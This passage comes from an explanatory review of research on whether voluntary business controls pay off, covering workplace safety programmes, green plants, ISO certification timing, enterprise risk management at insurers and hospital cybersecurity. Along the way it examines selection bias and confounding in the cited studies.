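Anthony Veltri, one of the researchers, attributes the advantage of less safe firms to their having less slack. In INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business Will Fail*, he argues that when workers do more with fewer pauses and spare materials, both productivity and accidents rise. An employer that keeps slack for safety loses that extra output, while injured workers bear much of the cost of accidents. Oregon's safety rules are at least as strict as the federal ones, so the penalty for safe organisations appeared even with a mandate in force.

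One problem is that long-lived organisations have more time to have accidents, which could produce the same pattern even if injuries did nothing to help a business. If every organisation has a 10% chance of a claim each year, 41% of those that last five years will have had one, compared with 88% of those that last twenty. Sorting organisations by whether they had ever had a claim would then make claims appear to prolong survival. Researchers can avoid this mistake by using quarterly records to compare organisations that are all still open at the same time.

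The other problem, which is harder to remove, is that demand affects both injuries and survival. A factory with a full order book runs extra shifts and more people get hurt, while a factory that is losing customers runs fewer hours, has fewer injuries and then closes. Pagell and colleagues controlled for growth, output per worker, staff turnover, industry and calendar time, but had to use proxies for some of these. If the proxies miss some of the decline before a closure, part of the apparent penalty for safety comes from that decline.

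Even so, the results are strong evidence against the claim that safety usually pays for itself. If injuries were very costly to employers, employers with more injuries should have closed sooner, especially over 25 years. The researchers could not observe why organisations with claims survived longer, so the slack explanation remains a hypothesis.

### How both safety results can be true

Pagell and Frank Wiengarten worked on both the certified manufacturer study and the Oregon study. In UCD's *Study warns that companies providing safe workplaces are 20% more likely to go under* (2020), Pagell says that some firms turn worker protection into a competitive advantage, but that they are not the norm.

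Self-selection can reconcile the results. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 million a year. Through new customers and fewer stoppages, it brings in $2.5 million a year at 5 companies out of 100 and $600,000 at the other 95. If only the 5 companies adopt it, each gains $1.5 million a year, and a study of adopters would find that the programme is profitable. If all 100 had to adopt it, the average company would lose about $305,000 a year. Only about 4% of the manufacturers that Lo and colleagues searched had a certificate, as one would expect if most companies judged that it would be unprofitable.

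The two studies also measured different things. Customers can see whether a firm has a certificate, and Lo and colleagues note that Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors ask suppliers for one. An Oregon hospital or timber yard with few injuries bears the costs of safety, but its customers may never look at its injury record, so perhaps none will pay for that safety.

The findings on firm size are harder to reconcile. The Oregon penalty for safety was greatest at large, established organisations, and the certified manufacturers were mostly large too. But "large" in Oregon meant more than 100 employees, while a listed manufacturer may have thousands and sell worldwide, so the conflict is smaller than it appears. Certification may also have raised sales without making safety itself profitable. In that case a certified company would gain from the certificate but still lose money on each accident it prevented.

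A company deciding whether to adopt early should therefore ask whether its customers want the control, because the average result for adopters doesn't apply to companies that would have refused the control. The Oregon result matters more for a regulator, because Rosbach reports in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that preventing all harm costs most organisations more than tolerating some.

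### A green premium that disappears

Telle, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *It pays to be green*, analyzed the same Norwegian plants in three ways and got different answers. Their data cover 1990 to 2001 and four heavily polluting industries: chemicals, metals, pulp and paper, and mineral products such as cement. They scored each plant by comparing its emissions relative to output with the cleanest record in the data. They measured profit as return on sales, the share of sales left after production costs.

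| Analysis | Link between a cleaner plant and its profit | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple correlation | 0.17 | Yes |
| Allowing for size, capital, regulation, industry and year | Return on sales about 0.6 points higher for a plant with twice the score | Yes |
| Also allowing for lasting differences between plants | About 0.1 points higher | No |

The last analysis uses repeated observations of 85 plants to estimate how much more or less profitable each one usually is, regardless of its emissions. This accounts for things the researchers cannot measure, such as a good location or skilled managers who both cut waste and raise profits.

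The profit measure leaves out the cost of borrowing money to buy cleaner equipment, so it favours plants that made such investments. Even so, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

But the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of about 0.5 points to a gain of about 0.8 for a doubling of the score. That range includes the earlier estimate of 0.6, so the data can't rule out the premium, and Telle and colleagues accept that it would be just as premature to conclude that green plants don't gain. Their method also assumes that a plant's usual profitability is unrelated to how clean it is, which would be wrong if, as feared, good management causes both. A statistical test gave no sign that the assumption was wrong, but with 85 plants it may miss a modest problem.

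The method also doesn't settle whether cutting emissions raises profits or profitable plants simply pollute less. A profitable plant can afford new machinery, which often pollutes less even if the plant didn't buy it for that reason. The researchers compared each year's profit with the previous year's emissions score to reduce this problem, but a plant that stays profitable for several years would still show the same pattern.

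### Votes that narrowly passed

A comparison between firms can be fairer when chance separates them than after any statistical adjustment. Shareholders sometimes vote on proposals that ask a company to do more about its environmental or social effects, often called corporate social responsibility (CSR). A company where 51% voted in favour is probably much like one where 49% did, so comparing the two is a regression discontinuity, like the comparison of banks on either side of the $10 billion line. A bank can manage its own size, but a few voters usually decide which side a company falls on.

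Cao, Liang and Zhan (2016), in *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, used these close votes to study competitors. Rivals of companies that narrowly passed a proposal had lower stock returns than rivals of companies that narrowly rejected one. They also had higher CSR scores the following year. Both effects were stronger where competition was more intense.

Investors may have expected the company to win customers from its rivals, or expected the rivals to spend money to keep up. The higher scores show that rivals responded quickly, so an early adopter's advantage may last only until competitors copy the control, which can happen without a mandate. If investors expected the rivals to spend more, a company can raise its rivals' costs even when no new law is coming.

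The comparison is fair, but it covers only close votes on shareholder proposals, while managers choose most voluntary controls themselves. Passed proposals are also often only advisory. If passing raises the chance that the company acts from 10% to 50%, the measured effect of passing is only 40% of the effect of acting.

### Why averaging many studies does not settle it

Pooling many small studies gives a much more precise estimate of the average effect than any single study can. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from one study to the next. If most studies fail to separate the effects of good management from those of good environmental practice, their average will have the same error.

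Telle and colleagues found that problem was common in the research they reviewed. A 1972 study of 17 paper companies found that cleaner ones earned more, while a 1992 study of 13 paper companies found the opposite, though often without statistical significance. Two studies from the 1990s, covering 127 and 243 American companies, allowed for factors such as company size and concluded that it paid to be green. The only earlier study Telle and colleagues knew of that allowed for unmeasured differences between companies, by Andrew King and Michael Lenox in 2001, covered 652 companies. It tended to find a gain from being green, but in some versions the gain was not distinguishable from zero.

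Publication bias, in which researchers or journals are more likely to publish significant results, can push an average further from the truth. A correlation has to be about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level in a study of 17 companies, but only about 0.13 in a study of 243. If the true correlation is 0.1, a study of 17 companies can reach significance only by overestimating it nearly fivefold, and a review that includes only such studies will overestimate it too. Reviewers can look for this bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones.

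The Norwegian plants illustrate how the two problems differ. A review that collected fifty correlations like their 0.17 could rule out chance and publication bias and still not show whether cleaner production had raised profits.

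## Early adopters compared with late ones

Most of the studies of profits compared adopters with non-adopters, which leaves open whether a firm should adopt early. Even when a control is worth having, a firm may do better to wait if the control will get cheaper or customers will come to value it more. Some researchers have therefore separated early adopters from late ones.

### Spanish prize winners

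Under total quality management, every department of a firm keeps measuring and improving its work to satisfy customers. In *TQM and Performance*, Corredor and Goñi (2010) studied 80 Spanish firms that won a national or regional prize for it between 1997 and 2003. They compared each winner with nine firms of similar size, in the same industry where possible. Expert committees award these prizes for management practice, not financial results.

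The researchers tested whether a firm's results changed in the year before the prize, the year of the prize or the year after, allowing for its previous results and for lasting differences between firms. Across all 80 winners, they found no change. But for firms that won between 1997 and 2000, which they call pioneers, return on assets rose by about one percentage point in the year after the prize. Cash flow, return on sales and output per employee also improved. Firms that won from 2001 to 2003 showed no significant gain.

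The average returns on assets are less clear-cut:

| Time | Pioneers | Firms compared with pioneers | Late winners | Firms compared with late winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the prize | 5.92% | 4.68% | 6.15% | 3.69% |
| Prize year | 6.32% | 5.74% | 4.95% | 3.90% |
| One year after | 6.66% | 4.38% | 4.37% | 3.09% |
| Two years after | 5.83% | 4.02% | 4.32% | 1.97% |
| Three years after | 5.15% | 2.85% | 4.26% | 4.82% |

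In the year after the prize, the pioneers' lead grew from 0.6 points to 2.3, mostly because the other firms' returns fell. Two years after the prize, late winners were further ahead of their comparison firms than pioneers were, but their results varied too much for that lead to be statistically significant.

The evidence for a difference between the two groups is also weaker than it appears. Judging by the published p-values, chance would produce a gap this large in return on assets about one time in ten if the prize had the same effect on both groups. The two groups' tables give identical estimates for output per employee, probably because of a copying error, so those estimates can't be used to compare the groups. The prize date is only a rough guide to when a firm adopted the system, since a firm that won in 2002 may have started before one that won in 1999.

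### Why the benefit might fade

Corredor and Goñi's explanation is that pioneers adopt a method to solve a problem, while later firms adopt it because others have. The best-known evidence for this is *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997), a study of more than 2,700 American hospitals. It found that early adopters of total quality management adapted it to become more efficient, while later adopters took on its standard form and gained legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accepted them as properly run. For example, an early hospital might have used the method to shorten waits for test results, while a later one set up the same committees as its neighbours.

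Competition can also erode the benefit. *ISO 9000 practices and financial performance* (Benner and Veloso, 2008) followed car-parts suppliers and found that the quality standard improved their financial results, but the improvement shrank over time. Suppose ten suppliers have an equal chance of winning a contract worth $1.2 million in profit, and a certificate costs $50,000. If all ten buy one and their chances remain equal, each has spent $50,000 without improving its odds.

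| Suppliers with a certificate | Expected profit of a certified supplier | Expected profit of an uncertified supplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $120,000 |
| Two, and the customer now insists on one | $550,000 | $0 |
| All ten | $70,000 | – |

The first two suppliers to certify do very well, but by the time all ten are certified, each is worse off than before the standard existed. The last supplier was still right to certify, because it would otherwise have earned nothing. A study that finds no improvement at late adopters may therefore miss a loss they avoided.

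The most detailed evidence comes from Lo and Yeung (2018), in *Quality Management Standards, Institutionalization and Organizational Implications*. They studied 531 listed American manufacturers that adopted ISO 9000 from 1990 onwards, and examined how the companies' results from the year of certification to three years later varied with the year of adoption. They allowed for each company's earlier performance and for changes at similar companies.

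| Outcome | Change for each year later that a company certified |
|---|---|
| Annual sales | +$44.8 million |
| Return on assets | −0.6 points |
| Operating income per employee | −$892 |
| Chief executive's salary | +$6,890 |

Using the share of the industry already certified instead of the year gave similar results. As the certificate became common, it seems to have brought in more customers and done less for efficiency. Chief executives were also paid more, although only 134 companies had salary data. The higher pay gives managers a personal reason to adopt late, even when shareholders gain little.

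The fall in efficiency may be partly due to the 2001 recession, which came soon after some companies certified around 2000. The researchers included the results of similar companies to adjust for such events, but those results carry almost no weight in the return-on-assets estimate, so some of the recession's effect may remain.

Late adopters do have one advantage, a lower cost of adopting (C). *Has ISO 9000 lost some of its lustre?* (2005) reports surveys of 283 Catalan companies in 1998 and 399 in 2002. Managers in the second survey saw smaller benefits from ISO 9000, but most still thought it worthwhile, and the costs of introducing and maintaining it had fallen substantially.

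### When it paid to certify before rivals

Comparing adopters only with other adopters separates the effect of timing from the effect of having the control at all. In *A competitive advantage from the implementation timing of ISO management standards*, Su, Dhanorkar and Linderman (2015) compared 101 listed American manufacturers that all eventually certified at least one site to the environmental standard ISO 14001. They measured how many years ahead of its industry's average each company certified.

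In industries with many competitors, certifying a year earlier than average was associated with a proportional increase of 7–10% in return on assets, which would raise a 4% return to about 4.3% or 4.4%. In industries dominated by a few companies, certifying early brought no significant gain in return on assets or return on sales. Su and colleagues suggest that a few large rivals watch one another closely and copy quickly, while a company among many can keep its lead for longer.

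The gain was also larger for companies that already held many certificates to the quality standard ISO 9001, which has similar requirements for documents, training and audits. Companies with little ISO 9001 experience did worst when they certified early. Su and colleagues argue that early adopters have few outside guides or experienced consultants, so they must rely on what they already know.

### Insurers that announced a new way of managing risk

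Enterprise risk management, in which one office looks at all of a company's risks together, is the clearest case of investors marking pioneers down. Eastman and Xu (2015), in *Market Reactions to Enterprise Risk Management Adoption*, searched news reports and company filings for the first sign that an American insurer had adopted it. Across all 43 insurers with a precise date, the average share-price reaction was close to zero. Splitting them by date gives a different picture:

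| Days counted | Adopted 1998–2005 | Adopted 2006–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement day and the next day | −1.47% | +0.54% |
| Announcement day and the next two days | −1.70% | +0.64% |
| Two days before to two days after | −0.30% | +0.96% |
| Five days before to five days after | +0.38% | +0.49% |

The early losses are significant only when counted from the announcement day, and the later gains pass only some of the statistical tests. By the rough arithmetic used for the cement company, the noise over three days is about 0.7% for the 15 early insurers and 0.5% for the 31 later ones, so the early loss of 1.70% is better supported than the later gain of 0.64%. The results are also preliminary. The two groups add up to 46 instead of 43, and Eastman and Xu had not yet searched for news about 174 of the 371 insurers on their list.

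They offer three reasons for the change:

- Investors came to understand what enterprise risk management was.
- Pioneers had to learn by trial and error, whereas later insurers could copy systems that worked and that their owners described at industry conferences.
- Rating agencies began to reward it. In October 2005 Standard & Poor's announced that it would assess insurers' risk management as a separate category, and A.M. Best, an agency that specialises in insurers, followed in February 2006. An insurer with a poor rating may be unable to sell to corporate clients.

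Only the last of these can be checked against share prices. If ratings mattered, insurers that already had the system should have gained when Standard & Poor's made its announcement. Their shares rose 2.16% over the eleven days around it, but this is significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant gain over shorter periods. A.M. Best's announcement had no measurable effect. The ratings may have influenced insurers more than investors, since more insurers adopted in 2006 than in any other year.

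The early losses also support the view that Hoyt and Liebenberg found a 20% premium because insurers that were already valuable chose to adopt. Their data cover 1998 to 2005. Eastman and Xu, who studied only insurers, found that announcements in those years lowered share prices or left them unchanged.

### Who adopts early

Early adopters often differed from other firms before they adopted. American companies that certified to ISO 14001 in its first two years already had a good environmental reputation and a strong international presence, though they were much like matched uncertified companies in quality and social responsibility. Certification probably confirmed a strategy that most of them were already following.

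Ozusaglam, Robin and Wong (2018), in *Early and late adopters of ISO 14001-type standards*, studied two samples of French firms. Adopters tended to be moderately large manufacturers that already used ISO 9001 or total quality management. In one sample, the early adopters were more technologically complex and more active in the European market. In the other sample, which may over-represent innovative firms, these differences were smaller.

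Early adopters are the firms for which a certificate should be cheapest and most useful, and this complicates every comparison with late ones. Suppose a certificate costs any firm $100,000 a year, and is worth $300,000 a year to an exporter with a quality system in place and $120,000 to a firm that sells only at home. The exporters adopt first because they gain more. A study would find that early adopters gained $200,000 a year and late adopters $20,000, even if the date of adoption made no difference. A domestic firm that adopted early would still gain only $20,000 a year.

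Matching firms on past profits doesn't remove differences in how much each firm stands to gain from the control, and neither does allowing for each firm's usual profitability, as Corredor and Goñi did. Su and colleagues' finding about experience is direct evidence of such differences.

Selection could also make pioneers look worse. Eastman and Xu cite earlier research that found companies with more volatile cash flows were more likely to adopt enterprise risk management. If the pioneers were the insurers with the most serious problems, investors may have taken the announcement as a sign of trouble they hadn't known about.

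After Ozusaglam and colleagues matched adopters with similar non-adopters, early adopters no longer had an advantage in labour productivity over late ones. Both groups were more productive than firms without the standard. This doesn't directly contradict Su and colleagues, because productivity can rise equally at two firms while only one wins customers from rivals. But it suggests that some of the gains attributed to moving first come from the characteristics of firms that move first.

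### Operations, signals and existing standards

Even with these doubts, the quality-management and insurance results differ enough to need an explanation. The early adopters may have been seeking different benefits. A factory that uses a quality system to reduce waste saves money even if no outsider knows about it. A control that works mainly as a signal earns nothing until outsiders know how to interpret it. When insurers announced enterprise risk management before 2005, few investors understood it and no rating agency scored it separately.

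ISO 9000 both improved efficiency and served as a signal to customers. Lo and Yeung's results suggest that early adopters gained more in efficiency and late adopters gained more in sales. A signal probably gains value as customers learn to ask for it, then loses value once every supplier has it, as in the example of the ten suppliers. If so, the best time to adopt a control for its signal is after customers start asking for it and before most rivals have responded, which may be a short period.

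Pioneers also differed in whether they had a standard to follow. ISO 9000 dates from 1987, so manufacturers that adopted it in the 1990s had written requirements and outside auditors from the start. The first insurers to adopt enterprise risk management had no comparable certificate to show investors and had to work out much of the system themselves. Among the ISO 14001 pioneers, those with experience of a similar standard did better.

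This explanation was fitted to the results afterwards, and the studies measured different things. A company's profits may rise over several years even if its shares fell on the day of the announcement. A better test would follow one control in two countries, only one of which had a published standard when the first firms adopted the control. The standard would probably lower early adopters' costs, but it would also make those firms easier to copy, so their advantage might not last as long.

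## Voluntary security measures and data breaches

The ISO 9000 pioneers were early because they certified before other firms. A hospital can also be early by buying security before it suffers a data breach rather than after, whatever other hospitals have done.

### Spending before a breach and after one

Kwon and Johnson found, in data from 2005 to 2009, that hospitals that spent on security before a breach (proactively) had fewer failures than those that spent in response to one (reactively). They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the rate at which organisations have breaches over time and how much each characteristic raises or lowers that rate. The model also uses data from organisations that never had a breach, by counting how long they went without one.

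The main analysis counted each organisation's security controls, and a second version valued them at market prices. In the second version, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower breach rate, while reactive spending made no measurable difference. The appendix with these figures doesn't say how large a unit is, so a hospital can't use them to work out what it gets for a dollar. The difference between the proactive and reactive results is also uncertain, because by rough arithmetic it is about 1.7 times its standard error, and researchers usually want about 2.

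Kwon and Johnson attribute the gap to how organisations learn. Attackers change their methods quickly, so a hospital that only fixes the cause of its last breach may be unprepared for the next one. But only hospitals that have already had a breach can spend reactively, and attackers may find those hospitals more attractive targets. Academic hospitals, for example, had about twice the breach rate of others.

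Proactive spending was also associated with smaller breaches and lower patient notification costs, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. That makes early spending better value than late spending, but it doesn't show that either saves a hospital more than it costs.

The benefit was smaller where a law applied, and each unit of proactive spending was associated with a breach rate only about 0.9% lower. Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary spending reduces breaches more than spending prompted by regulators. A hospital under pressure may concentrate on satisfying the rule instead of studying its own weaknesses. Another possible explanation is that extra spending had fewer breaches left to prevent, as the diminishing returns in the Gordon-Loeb model would predict. For an organisation with no security spending, the law was associated with a breach rate about 79% lower.

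### The same products, different results

Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted how many of ten kinds of security product each had, from firewalls to fingerprint scanners. Hospitals with more of these products had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Their explanation is symbolic adoption, which they compare to a house with an alarm company's sticker in the window but no alarm. A hospital might have outdated encryption, a product that doesn't connect to its other systems, or one that its staff don't know how to use. It can tell regulators and patients that it has the product, but it gets little protection.

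Angst and colleagues could not observe which hospitals behaved this way, so they used a growth mixture model, which assumes that the hospitals belong to two hidden groups and estimates each hospital's probable group from its breach records. In one group, the chance of a breach stayed roughly flat after 2006, however many products the hospital had. In the other, it rose steeply, and faster at hospitals with more products. The predicted chance of a breach in 2013 was 38 percentage points higher in this second group, which they labelled symbolic.

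Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, religious, slower to adopt new technology, and part of small hospital systems. Angst and colleagues had predicted all of these traits, arguing for instance that small hospitals lack the money to build security into daily work and that for-profit ones want quick returns. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the steady group, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

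This is weaker evidence of symbolic adoption than it may seem. The model sorted hospitals by their breaches, so the symbolic group was bound to have a worse record. Traits such as size and age are an independent check, but a small, old hospital may have more breaches for reasons unrelated to how sincerely it uses its security products.

The group must also have been small. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals had a breach in 2013, so a group with a 38% chance of one can have contained at most about 320 hospitals, or one in eighteen. When a hospital system had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it at every hospital in the system, because most hospitals share patient records across their system. One break-in at a for-profit chain of 100 hospitals would therefore count as 100 breaches and make for-profit ownership appear to raise the risk of a breach.

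### Why more security can go with more breaches

Symbolic adoption is only one possible reason for the pattern. Woods and Böhme reviewed studies of cyber losses in *SoK* (2021) and found that simple comparisons can make security spending, and even installing software updates, look harmful. An organisation's breaches also depend on how hard attackers try and how much it has for them to attack. A bank attracts more attackers than a bakery, so it buys more security and may still have more breaches. When studies account for these differences, security helps explain which organisations have breaches.

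*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) describes research on web hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as fake login pages. Adding dozens of security metrics explained only another 3%.

Breaches also cause firms to spend on security. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) paired 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries.

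| | Security products in 2018 | Security products in 2022 | Core security categories covered in 2018 (of four) | Core categories covered in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked in 2019 or 2020 | 2.43 | 6.51 | 1.31 | 1.91 |
| No disclosed attack | 2.46 | 5.11 | 1.41 | 1.37 |

In 2018, the organisations that criminals later attacked with ransomware had about as many security products as those that disclosed no attack. By 2022 the attacked organisations had more, so the 2022 figures alone could suggest that security products attract ransomware. The extra growth in their total number of products is not statistically significant, but the extra growth in core categories is. In this small sample, simply owning more products doesn't seem to have kept attackers away.

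Better security can also increase the number of breaches a firm detects. Suppose one hospital buys monitoring software that cuts its break-ins from ten to five and detects 80% of those five, so the hospital reports four. A similar hospital without the software has ten break-ins, detects 20% of them, and reports two. The safer hospital then has twice as many breaches on record.

Researchers mostly see breaches that organisations discover and disclose, and they count even those differently. Kwon and Johnson identified 234 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, and Angst and colleagues identified 515 from the same databases, largely because the two studies treated hospital systems differently.

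Attackers who move to weaker targets cause the opposite error, making a control look better than it is. Suppose criminals break into 20 firms a year regardless of firms' controls, and half of all firms adopt a control. Break-ins fall from 10 to 4 among adopters and rise from 10 to 16 among the other firms. Adopters now have 75% fewer break-ins than the others, but their own risk has fallen by only 60%, and society has gained nothing because there are still 20 break-ins. If every firm adopted the control, each half would again have 10 break-ins.

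Kwon and Johnson's results don't fit this pattern well. Security spending had a larger benefit across a whole state than at the organisation that paid for it, so other hospitals seem to have gained too. Attackers may still have moved to other states or industries.

### An attempt to isolate the effect in Israel

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses unusually good data from an official Israeli survey in 2020–2021. The law required firms to answer, and 81% of those selected did. The survey asked which of 20 security controls they used and whether they had handled a cyberattack in the past year.

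Gandal and colleagues first found the familiar pattern, that firms with more incidents had more controls. They then used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many controls a firm has but should not otherwise affect incidents. Their instrument was whether a firm had fully followed security guidance that the government published in 2017, and they studied the 993 firms that knew about the guidance.

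| | Firms that fully followed the guidance | Other firms that knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of controls | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Had to handle an attack | 42% | 49% |

If the extra 1.1 controls account for the whole 7-point gap, each control lowers the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points. The full analysis also adjusts for firm size, industry and internet use. It estimates that adopting six basic controls, such as prompt updates and two-factor login, cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42% among large firms that make heavy use of online sales and cloud services.

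The result depends on the assumption that following the guidance reduces incidents only by adding controls. But Gandal and colleagues treat following the guidance as a sign that a firm is vigilant. A vigilant firm probably also configures its controls better and trains its staff, and the estimate would include those benefits in the effect of the number of controls. The survey counted attempted attacks as incidents if a security team had to deal with them, and only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm. The estimate is good evidence that security helps, but it doesn't measure how much money a firm saves.

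### How well organisations use a control

The benefit of a security control can depend on how a firm uses it. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. In Microsoft's data, two-factor login cut the risk of an intruder taking over an account by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh ranked eleven controls by how much they reduced its clients' cyber insurance claims, two-factor login came last. Companies may have applied it to only some accounts, or Marsh's clients may face more skilled attackers. The review concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, a study of 260 listed US companies over eight years, similarly found that security spending may not prevent breaches unless security awareness also rises.

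Microsoft sells the product it evaluated, and Marsh tested each control separately, so Marsh's results could reflect how well run the companies were. Another industry study in the review suggests that such differences matter. Organisations with two-factor login paid 69% of ransom demands, compared with 81% for those without it. Two-factor login does not help a victim recover its files, so the organisations that used it were probably better prepared in general.

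Certification might encourage hospitals to use their controls properly. The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and hospitals attested that they met federal "meaningful use" criteria, which included protecting patients' data. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that attested to the first stage of these criteria with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how their breaches changed.

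| Kind of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, by staff | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by staff | No link | No link |

Staff may have made more mistakes while learning the new systems, or the systems may have made it easier to notice mistakes. The short-lived gain against outsiders would make sense if hospitals closed known gaps to attest and then stopped looking for new ones.

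### Cyber Essentials

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, an outside body reviews the organisation's self-assessment, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Some central government contracts require a certificate, but the scheme is voluntary for most organisations. In early 2024 just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

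The most striking evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In a speech later that year, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister put the figure at 92% and said it proved that the scheme worked.

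It proves less than that, because the organisations chose whether to certify. Suppose only careful organisations get the certificate, and half of the uncertified ones are careful and half careless. The table shows how much of an 80% gap selection alone would then explain.

| Careless organisations' risk, relative to careful ones | Gap if the certificate did nothing | Cut in claims that the certificate must cause to reach 80% |
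|---|---|---|
| The same | 0% | 80% |
| 3 times as high | 50% | 60% |
| 5 times as high | 67% | 40% |
| 9 times as high | 80% | 0% |

For selection alone to explain the gap, careless organisations would have to be nine times as likely to claim as careful ones. That seems high, so the controls probably prevent some claims. But a threefold or fivefold difference is plausible and would explain much of the gap.

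Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, and the results suggest this kind of selection. Certificate holders rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. They also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer and one of the case studies, already met about 90% of the requirements when it assessed itself.

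The insurance itself may widen the gap in claims, for two reasons that have nothing to do with preventing attacks. Organisations with turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of cover free with their certificate, but some already have a larger policy and might claim on that instead. Organisations that seek out the same cover without a certificate may do so because they expect trouble.

Supporters also cite a laboratory test in which the controls fully or partly blocked 98.5% of 137 known software weaknesses. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* points out that the researchers picked the weaknesses at random and assumed that firms installed updates on time. Attackers choose the weaknesses that work best, and many firms update late.

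IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* reports that the financial adviser St James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms. St James's Place says that incidents fell by about 80%. This evidence is more promising because every partner had to comply, so careful firms could not simply opt in. But IASME runs the scheme, and without a comparison group, other changes at the time could explain some of the fall.

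The commercial benefit is easier to see. The most common main reason holders gave for first getting certified, at 35%, was that government contracts required it. Holders said a third of the contracts they had entered into over the previous year required a certificate, and 69% thought it had made them more competitive. Investors may respond less favourably, since one study that Gandal and colleagues cite found that share prices fell when companies complied with ISO 27001, the information security standard. For a small supplier that needs government work, though, the certificate can pay for itself even if it never prevents a breach.

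## Voluntary programmes and injuries, pollution and bank losses

Governments require firms to report injuries, toxic releases and bad loans, so these are easier to count than data breaches, which firms can fail to notice. Researchers have used those reports to test whether voluntary controls reduce harm.

### Safety certificates

Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, describe how a safety certificate should prevent injuries. Auditors find gaps in how a workplace manages safety, and managers then improve the system, for example by assessing risks regularly and involving workers. The better system leads to practical protection, such as barriers against falls, and fewer people get hurt. Most studies look only at certification and injuries, so when a certificate fails to reduce injuries, they can't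 show which step failed.

The strongest evidence that certificates work comes from an American study by Viswanathan and colleagues. It separated the selection effect from the change after certification, when injury and illness cases fell by 20%. Cases that put a worker on restricted duties or in a different job fell by 24%.

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose uncertified workplaces average 5 cases a year per 100 workers, and workplaces about to certify average 4.5. If certification cuts their rate by 20%, it falls to 3.6. The gap between the two groups is then 1.4 cases, of which 0.5 existed before certification and 0.9 came from it.

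In Denmark, the whole difference in severe accident risk between certified and uncertified workplaces seems to have existed before certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones, using accident records from 2010 to 2018. The certified workplaces had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification and a 15% lower risk three years after it. Certification also did not reduce the total number of reportable accidents.

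Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that the early gap arose either because safer workplaces chose to certify or because workplaces became safer while they prepared. The first explanation seems more likely. The American manufacturers in Lo and colleagues' study took six to eighteen months to prepare, so most Danish workplaces had probably not begun preparing two years before certification.

The American and Danish results differ less than they appear to. The Danish data allow for a further fall of up to about 17% after certification, by a rough calculation from the published margins of error. A true fall of 10% would fit the Danish data and may also fit the American data, since the 20% figure has its own margin of error.

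The mix of workplaces may also matter. *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001* (Lafuente and Abad, 2018) found that certification in Spain reduced accidents more in manufacturing than in offices or on construction sites. Danish certificate holders include municipal workplaces. The injury records also differ. American employers record their own injuries, and managers who want to keep a certificate have a reason to underreport them.

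Symbolic adoption is probably not the main reason for the Danish result. Madsen and colleagues surveyed 630 certified Danish workplaces and 1,917 uncertified ones, all with a safety committee. On average, the certified workplaces reported doing more, both in procedures such as risk assessment and in practical measures such as preventing accidents. A small group of certified workplaces had many procedures but few practical measures, which looks like symbolic adoption, and another small group did much less than the uncertified workplaces. Managers' and workers' representatives answered for their own workplaces and may have overstated what was done.

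### Inspections by lottery

Two American safety programmes used lotteries to decide where to send government inspectors. A lottery can remove, on average, the differences between workplaces that matching misses. Because employers had no say in whether an inspector came, studies of these programmes measure the effect of outside checks, not of voluntary adoption.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected California workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell 26% more (8% to 51%). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or the chance of staying in business.

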